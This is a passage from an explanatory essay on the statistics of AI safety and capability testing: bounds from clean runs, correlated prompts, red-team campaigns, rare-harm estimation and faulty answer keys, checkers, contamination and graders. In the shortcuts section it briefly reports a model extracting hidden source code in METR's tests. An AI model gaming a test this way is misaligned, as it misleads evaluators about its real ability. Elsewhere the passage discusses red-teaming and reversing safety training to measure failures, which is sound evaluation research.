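With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and a requirement that the odds at least halve, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful responses per 100,000. Kaur argues that for rates below this boundary, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that the rates for requests about biological or nuclear weapons are that low, since nobody has good measurements of them.

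Kaur calls this an impossibility result, but the boundary depends on how many cases a tester can run. Two of the testers in the Singapore pilot used tens or even hundreds of thousands, and a developer that could run a million would lower the boundary tenfold. Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires ten times as many cases.

The required ratio should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe before testing, Kaur's rule is to release it only if the ratio is 0.01 or lower. Her table shows how many prompts an evaluator must run without a harmful response to support each of several claims.

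| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a calculated bound, at 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
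| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports every claim in the 1% column except the last. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough for the whole 1% column but only the first two claims at 0.1%. So she rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can provide strong evidence about common harms, and she wants developers to state which claim a result supports. (The 92,097 in the table nearly matches the 92,100 for the *Starter Kit* footnote, but only because halving the harm rate happens to make the two formulas almost equal. They answer different questions.)

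Evaluators should pick the column by asking which harm rate would be unacceptable. At the hospital, a rate of 0.01% would mean two dangerous drafts a year. The hospital would have to check 29,956 letters, about a year and a half of discharges, to have a 95% chance of catching an assistant that bad. It is better off testing a few hundred letters and putting the remaining effort into helping the signing doctors notice mistakes.

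The sample sizes also depend on r. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one instead of half, a tenfold fall in the odds at 1% would take 255 prompts instead of 458. A developer can therefore make a test look more persuasive by choosing an acceptable rate further below the elevated one, so readers should check which two rates were compared. The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur acknowledges that published estimates for leading models are sparse, and that a stricter grader would raise the rate by counting more responses as harmful. She considers her conclusions at 1% and 0.01% more robust than her exact percentages. A bound covers only prompts like those in the test, unless the evaluator can link the test prompts to real use.

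### Why comparing two models takes more prompts

Developers often want to say that a new model is safer than the last one, but showing this takes many more prompts than showing that its harm rate is below some limit. Ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 prompts, while Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

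The difference comes from chance variation in both counts. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, the old model would give about 5.2 harmful responses on average and the new one 2.6. The gap of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 2.8, so the safer model will quite often do no better, and the chance of detecting the improvement is only 23%. With 3,679 prompts each, the expected counts are 37 and 18, and the gap is about two and a half standard deviations.

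Kaur treats the two sets of results as independent. A paired comparison on the same prompts may need fewer of them. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, about 1,350 prompts would be enough, which is still more than four times as many as the bound requires.

If two models both show no failures in a test, the test can't show which of them fails less often. Reichherzer and colleagues give an example with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they trained further to write more secure code. The task was to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. With 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically both show no failures, which makes it impossible to tell whether the training helped. Confirming that it did took a few hundred thousand runs.

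### Related prompts

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the people who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template. If a model recognises a template as a request for malware, it will probably refuse all the variations, and the later ones add little information. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of trials = n / design effect

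Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 520 prompts are made from 20 templates, with 26 prompts each, they count as 520 trials when ρ is 0 but only 20 when ρ is 1, because the model then treats all versions of a template alike. A correlation of just 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.5, so the prompts count as about 149 trials. The upper bound after a test without failures then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between groups.

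Measured correlations can be higher than 0.1. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its 8,830 responses come from the same 350 prompts given to different models under different settings. Responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.171, which produces a design effect of 5.15. The responses are therefore worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. The main findings still held in a reanalysis by prompt.

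*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each rule, and models tended to get nearly all the questions on a rule right or nearly all wrong. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as around 130 independent questions, too few to separate the three leading models.

Safety tests have the same weakness, because attack writers often build many attacks around one known vulnerability. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts from four attack sets by similarity of meaning. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They used two small, older models, so the exact factors may not apply to current models.

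The correction is especially difficult when a test has no failures, because evaluators estimate ρ from how failures cluster. They then have to take ρ from an earlier model or a similar test, or assume a cautious value.

### Prompts and responses

Models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so counting prompts and counting responses give different failure rates. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card, or developer's report, for Claude 2. It described 328 held-out prompts and four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting by prompt gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

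But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate of bad responses matters more for predicting harm in use, because users see individual responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate this rate from the card. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The 1,640 responses also weren't independent trials, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

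Kaur also looked at nine public reports by AI developers. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and no report included the information needed to correct for related prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing with a single response per prompt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first recorded one response to each request, generated by always picking the most probable next word or word fragment, and then sampled 10,000 responses to each.

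| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When tested with one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama has answered harmfully at least once on a share of requests 10 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The result after 10,000 responses matters less to an ordinary user than to a company whose service might face a scripted attack or many people sending similar requests.

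A few repetitions wouldn't have revealed most of this. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million and a budget of ten responses per prompt. The chance of seeing that output at least once in those ten responses is about one in 100,000.

### When the trial is a whole campaign

When a red teamer sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages aren't independent. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

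One campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds harm in a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in a model with acceptable risk. If n independent campaigns find nothing,

likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

In one of Kaur's invented examples, where q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single campaign that finds nothing divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get the same effect at a harm rate of 0.1%.

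How much a failed red-team campaign lowers the odds that a model is risky depends on how much more likely the campaign is to find harm in a risky model than in an acceptable one. If it would find harm in 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If both chances are 90%, a failed campaign is no evidence at all, however skilled the red team. This can happen when testers count trivial rule-breaking as success, because they will then succeed against almost any model. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a red team is useful, unless its clients also know how often it succeeds against acceptable models.

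Evaluators can estimate q₁ by testing a positive control, a model known to have the problem, but a precise estimate takes many campaigns. If 9 out of 10 campaigns find the problem, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, a campaign that finds nothing only halves the odds that the model has the problem, whereas at 90% it would divide them by nine. Estimating q₀ is harder, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. And if the new model recognises the test when the control didn't, the measured q₁ will be too high for the new model.

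### Estimating rates too low to count

Kaur's boundary applies to evaluators who sample from the model and count failures. She leaves open whether better methods could need fewer trials than counting does as harm becomes rarer. Some methods already do for individual prompts.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If an answer has a 10% chance in the unsafe version and a 0.01% chance in the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method's estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

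Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model, and go further in the same direction, until failures are common enough to count. In the secure-code example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at the setting they chose. They use the probabilities of the words in those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate falls as the setting moves back towards the real model, and extrapolate from there. With about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a larger number that needed no grading, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000.

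Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. But one was five times too high, and another was only 12% of the true rate, which would make a model look about eight times safer than it is. The tests covered one small model and short pieces of code. The method also requires the word probabilities from two versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside evaluator of a closed model usually doesn't.

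Both methods estimate how often a model fails on prompts that someone has already chosen. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a proven lower bound on the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt. Such a bound can establish a minimum level of danger, but it can't certify that the model is safe.

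### From a finite test to a general claim

Some claims about a model cannot be proved by any finite number of tests, even if it passes them all. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a capability as a claim about a model's behaviour over a whole family of tasks. For example, "can add" is a claim about all sums, but a test includes only some of them. The claim must also specify how to combine the results, such as by taking the average or the worst case, and what a test can prove depends heavily on that rule.

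Random sampling is enough to estimate an average over the family. The evaluator needs no assumptions about how the model works, and the number of samples depends on the precision required, not on the size of the family. The rule of three is a result of this kind.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing in m settings that have nothing in common may take m times as many samples as testing in one, and that finding only the worst setting can take as many samples as measuring them all. If the hospital's 400 clean letters came equally from ten wards, the bound for the whole hospital is 0.75%, but the bound for any one ward, based only on its own 40 letters, is 7.2%. If the wards treat similar patients, letters from one ward also provide evidence about the others, and Wu and colleagues show how to use that overlap to reduce the total number of samples.

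It is harder to show that a model never fails than that it rarely fails. Take a task with 30 binary inputs, which has about 1.07 billion possible cases, and a program that is correct on all of them except 101 consecutive ones. An evaluator who tries a million random cases has about a 91% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three still holds, since it allows up to about 3,200 failing cases, but the evaluator can't tell this program from a perfect one. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing each case in light of earlier results doesn't solve this problem in general. Even a simple program can have this fault, because two comparisons are enough to define the failing range.

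Their proof covers logical circuits, and they expect similar limits for neural networks but haven't proved them. The proof also assumes that the evaluator sees only inputs and results, so it doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internals. It is compatible with Kaur's calculations, which give the number of trials needed to make a given harm rate implausible. That number is always finite, though sometimes impractically large, but no number of trials of the same kind can show that the rate is exactly zero.

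A test without failures can prove more when the evaluator knows something about how the program works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen inputs is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all cases, so if an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 random cases correctly. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model, whose failures may be confined to a few unusual requests.

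## How the quality of test cases limits every result

The upper bound on a clean result holds only if every test case is sound and the grader judges every response correctly. Few real tests meet both conditions. An answer key may be wrong, a grading program may reject correct work, or a model may have seen the answers in training. Running more test cases of the same quality doesn't correct these errors, because the share of faulty cases stays the same and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong figure.

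Any of these faults can spoil any kind of evaluation, but each tends to do the most damage to one.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Purpose it harms most |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Lowers it, most of all for the best models | Benchmarking |
| Ambiguous task | Lowers it | Capability discovery |
| Shortcut | Raises it, though measured effects are mixed | Capability discovery |
| Checker that rejects correct work | Lowers it | Capability discovery |
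| Checker that accepts wrong work | Raises it | Functional accuracy testing |
| Contamination | Raises it, by different amounts for different models | Benchmarking |
| Narrow coverage | Either | Risk testing |
| Unreliable grader | Either, but false alarms dominate when harm is rare | Risk testing |

### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam had far more faulty questions than most people who cited its scores probably assumed. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists reviewed each problem, answer and worked solution, several AI models attempted the questions, and experts at Alibaba made the final decisions. They verified 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because nobody available could determine whether they were sound.

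The corrections raised most models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 11.5. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a score. On questions where the problem or the answer changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Together, these gains suggest that about a quarter of the questions scored had a fault that could cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

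One such question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of pieces the second would accept if both were the same model. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that computer routines round numbers differently, but the algorithm itself accepts every piece in that case.

When an answer key is wrong, several strong models often agree on a different answer. Wrong keys also make models look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) proposes a low-effort screen for multiple-choice tests that replaces the wrong options with unrelated city names. The right answer should then be obvious, so a person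 checks any question that models still get wrong.

Wrong keys matter most near the top of the scale. Let f be the share of keys that are wrong, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of the wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

score = a(1 − f) + mf

If 8% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 92%, or 920 out of 1,000. Suppose a second model gets 900 of the 920 correctly keyed questions right and matches 30 of the 80 wrong answers, because it makes the same natural mistakes as the people who wrote the key. It scores 930, ahead of the more accurate model. Scores near 92% on this test therefore can't be used to rank models by accuracy, however many questions the test has.

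An evaluator who can't check every answer in the key can check a random sample. If 16 of 200 sampled answers are wrong, probably between 5% and 13% of the whole key is wrong, so a perfect solver would score between 87% and 95%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, where scores were far below the ceiling, correcting the answer keys narrowed the gaps between the seven models with published results but did not change their order. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

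Wrong answer keys can also hide real failures, because developers get used to blaming the last few errors on the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks considered saturated. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. At least 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were caused by faults in the test.

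The remaining failures were real mistakes by the models, and on most of the cleaned tasks, no model scored 100%. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the models had to decide whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee. Most answered incorrectly. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these failures are out of date, but a buyer who needs a system to be right nearly every time still can't treat its last few errors as noise without examining them.

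The method misses an error in the answer key when all the models happen to give the same wrong answer. The hospital's test can also miss errors in its answer key, which is the patient's record. If a nurse entered the wrong dose in the record, a discharge letter that repeats it counts as correct.

### Ambiguous tasks

An ambiguous task has more than one defensible answer, but the answer key accepts only one. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K problem that starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions "each of the twenty stalls". Good models disagree with each other on ambiguous tasks, whereas they tend to agree on a different answer when the key is wrong. In capability discovery, an evaluator may mistake failures caused by flawed test cases for a limit of the model's ability.

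Faulty test cases have been a serious problem in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent errors on six benchmarks and decide whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The first figure corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202 questions, and the second to about 91 out of the 116 that remained, so the whole increase comes from removing questions. Removing defective questions is fair, but for this benchmark the physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt. Any faults that helped the model stayed in, so 78.7% is probably a little too high.

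The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions, for example by stating a missing assumption, and removed only one. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is about 12 more correct answers on nearly the same set of questions.

Unpublished questions by leading experts can be ambiguous too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. After the final runs, the researchers found that two prompts had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they extended the answer key to accept the alternatives they had seen. With 50 problems, each of these decisions can change a score by 2 percentage points.

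As models become more accurate than the people who write answer keys, a disagreement between a model and the key becomes stronger evidence that the key is wrong. But reviewers tend to check only the answers marked wrong, so their corrections mostly raise scores. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would help estimate how many of them are wrong.

Evaluators can handle an ambiguous question by adding the missing assumption, accepting every defensible answer, or dropping the question. In a functional accuracy test, dropping it is often a mistake, because real requests are ambiguous too. If a patient's notes give two follow-up dates, the hospital should keep the case and count a letter as correct only if it flags the conflict.

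### Shortcuts

Shortcuts let a model get the right answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. They do the most damage to capability discovery, where a success would otherwise be the best evidence available. In an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, but a test case's wording can also create a shortcut by accident.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recycling question with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also pick the can without a shortcut, by noticing that the others are hard to recycle, guessing what the question was, and answering it properly.

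Evaluators have long tested for shortcuts by hiding the question and checking how often models still answer correctly. Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question, and counted a correct answer as a shortcut only when the guess was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Across the 12 benchmarks they studied, models did not do consistently better on questions with shortcuts, so the older method seems to exaggerate the problem.

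To fix a multiple-choice test, evaluators have to rewrite the options so that no cue singles out the correct one. For agent tests, they have to read the successful runs to see how the agent succeeded, and close any loopholes they find.

### Checkers that get the verdict wrong

Many tests use a program to check answers, and the program can reject correct ones. This happened on PHYBench, one of the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed. Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the checker compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit.

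Coding benchmarks have a harder version of this problem, because there are many ways to fix a bug. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, a model changes the code and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, and the total may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 problems.

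About a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. About another fifth had tests for behavior that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

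OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, but it had also built SWE-bench Verified and promoted Pro, so its audits of both benchmarks went against its own earlier judgement.

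Some of the faults in Pro pushed scores up. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the broken 30% had all been impossible, no model could have passed more than 70%, so models must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share found by the agents' review. Lenient tests do the most harm in functional accuracy testing, because the buyer will use the faulty work.

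Tasks for other kinds of agents can have the same weakness. Suppose a simulated customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The database should stay unchanged, so a checker that inspects only the database would pass an agent that does nothing. The checker should also test whether the agent's reply explains the refusal.

Evaluators can test a checker before they use it on a model:

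- Run an agent that does nothing. Any task it passes needs a stricter check.
- Submit several correct solutions by people who haven't seen the tests. If the checker rejects one, it is too narrow.
- Submit work with deliberate mistakes and see whether it passes.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material. It harms benchmarking most, because it raises some models' scores more than others. If every model gained five points, the ranking would not change.

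In the same audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce details they should not have known about some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the bug report and the official fix, including the exact line numbers. These results show that the models had been exposed to particular tasks, but they don't measure how much of the models' scores depends on that exposure.

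Contamination can also let a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2. A better programmer who didn't know the project would probably have failed, so passing such a task is a sign of exposure to the project rather than skill.

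To estimate how much contamination inflates scores, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, ten models averaged 85% on the questions that were online and 75% on the rest. Across all 12 benchmarks, the averages were 78% and 76%, and on several benchmarks the models scored higher on the questions that weren't found online. Questions that people copy onto study websites may also be easier than others, and the search missed many copies, so these figures give only a rough estimate of the effect.

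The simplest fix, writing new questions, works only for a while. TheoPhysEval's problems were unpublished when the models attempted them, but anyone can now download them. Keeping the test data secret from developers works for longer. NIST (2026) does this in a testing programme that it began in July 2026. Outside organisations supply an original dataset and a meaningful task, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results for one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

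Secrecy makes the other faults harder to find. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified were possible because the auditors could read the questions, but nobody outside NIST and the data provider can read these. NIST could ask independent experts to review a sample under a confidentiality agreement, and publish questions once it retires them. It may also need to limit how often a developer can submit, since a developer who sees enough scores can tune a model to the test without reading it.

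### Narrow coverage

A test with perfect answer keys and a perfect checker can still leave out cases that matter. Suppose the discharge assistant writes correct letters for 98% of patients without kidney disease but only 80% of those with it, who need adjusted doses. If patients with kidney disease are a tenth of all patients and the test leaves them out, the measured accuracy will be 98%. Accuracy on the wards will be 96.2%, so the error rate will be almost double what the hospital expects.

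The scores themselves give no hint of this. The hospital has to compare its test cases with its real patients, by age, ward, illness and type of record. IMDA gives four criteria for a good test set:

- It represents the product's purpose. A system that helps with medical documents should get realistic notes and summaries, not multiple-choice questions.
- It covers the relevant topics, including rare ones, at different levels of difficulty or severity.
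- It reflects the ways people use the product. That includes direct and indirect requests, confident and inexperienced users, and people with bad intentions.
- It is large enough to cover the relevant risks, but small enough for people to review.

These criteria can conflict. A random sample of discharges meets the first one almost automatically but probably includes no malicious users, so the hospital needs a separate set for risk. IMDA also recommends involving subject experts and, where data are scarce, suggests generating artificial cases from a small set of real ones. Artificial cases can make a test much bigger without covering more kinds of case. If none of the original records concerned kidney disease, the generated ones may not either.

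Narrow coverage does the most harm in risk testing, because the missing cases may be the dangerous ones. Adding more philosophy questions to the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied would not have shown whether a model can evade human oversight.

### Unreliable graders

Risk tests often produce too many responses for people to read, so evaluators use an AI model to grade them. According to IMDA, such graders may favour longer answers, give different verdicts on different runs, and share the weakness being tested. Simple rules are cheaper and more consistent, but they miss paraphrased or misspelled harmful content.

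When harm is rare, even a fairly good grader can give a badly wrong rate. Suppose a model responds harmfully 0.1% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. This is what 100,000 responses would look like on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

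The grader's flags give a harm rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 93% of them are false. If a new version of the model halved the true rate to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.08% to 1.04%. A slight change in the model's style that made safe answers look more suspicious could easily hide the improvement.

In principle, evaluators can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

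With these figures, the estimated harm rate is (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If evaluators believed the false alarm rate was 0.9%, they would estimate the harm rate at 0.23%, and if they believed it was 1.1%, they would get a negative number. An evaluator who checked 1,000 safe responses and found 10 false alarms would know only that the false alarm rate was between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The formula is much more useful when harm is common. For example, it corrects a reported rate of 20% to 24%, and small errors in the false alarm rate barely change that estimate.

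For rare harms, it is better to have people read everything the grader flagged. They would read 1,079 responses instead of 100,000 and find the 80 real cases among them. Dividing 80 by the grader's catch rate of 0.8 then gives the correct total of 100.

This requires a good estimate of the catch rate, and a random sample of unflagged responses won't provide one, because only about one in 5,000 is harmful. Evaluators can instead give the grader responses that experts have already judged harmful. If it catches 160 out of 200, its catch rate for responses of that kind is probably between 74% and 85%. The grader may still catch a smaller share of the new model's harmful responses if they are more subtle.

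Missed harms also weaken a clean result. With 520 prompts and a perfect grader, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful responses, the bound rises to 0.57% / 0.8, or about 0.72%, because the test limits only the rate of harm that the grader can detect. A grader that also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would be expected to raise about five false alarms in 520. It has only a 0.5% chance of raising no flags, so an evaluator who sees none should check that the grader is working. Normally, a result is clean only after people have read the flags and rejected them.

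### Rating a benchmark before relying on it

Few buyers have time to audit a benchmark, so a rating of its quality would be useful. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, developed a method called BenchRisk. They studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which one could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and its risk is

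risk = severity × likelihood

In BenchRisk, a benchmark earns points for every precaution that lowers the risk. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. Limiting the number of runs cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

The points add up to a score out of 100 on each of five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how long the benchmark stays useful). Most benchmarks did badly on longevity because their questions were public. GPQA scored 5 and Humanity's Last Exam scored 11. AILuminate, a safety benchmark with a private grader, had the highest average, 74. One of BenchRisk's authors also worked on AILuminate, so that result warrants some caution.

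The ratings depend on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. The scores also measure precautions rather than faults, so a benchmark with a good review procedure could still have wrong answer keys. BenchRisk is perhaps most useful as a list of questions to ask a benchmark's developers. A buyer should also check the lowest of the five scores, since a high average doesn't help if the answers are unreliable.

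### When the audit is wrong

Audits are also measurements, and they can fail in ways that their results don't reveal. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small models. They changed the format or wording of questions to see whether scores stayed stable when the meaning was the same. On two benchmarks, one of the formatting changes never reached the prompts that the program scored, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable.

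In another case, the program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's responses and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing an old bug, the researchers also introduced a new one that made some of the measured changes exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after the rerun.

This single case study doesn't show how common such bugs are. Li and colleagues also report that none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed their checklist for trustworthy results. No combination could have passed, because two of the six checks were still only proposals, so this result isn't evidence against the benchmarks.

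Repairing a benchmark can also add faults. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by using language models to write more wrong options. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The marked answer is "zero", but "does not change" is also an option and is marked wrong. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix badly written TruthfulQA questions, the models introduced new errors in more than half of them.

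Auditors can guard against this by planting faults and checking whether the audit finds them, then repeating the check after every repair. Suppose the hospital tests its two reviewing doctors this way, slipping 20 letters with dangerous errors into their pile, and they catch 17. The clean retest of 400 letters put the rate of dangerous errors below 0.75%, but if the doctors catch only 85% of them, the bound rises to 0.88%. Twenty letters are too few to measure the catch rate well. It could be as low as 62%, which would raise the bound to 1.2%.
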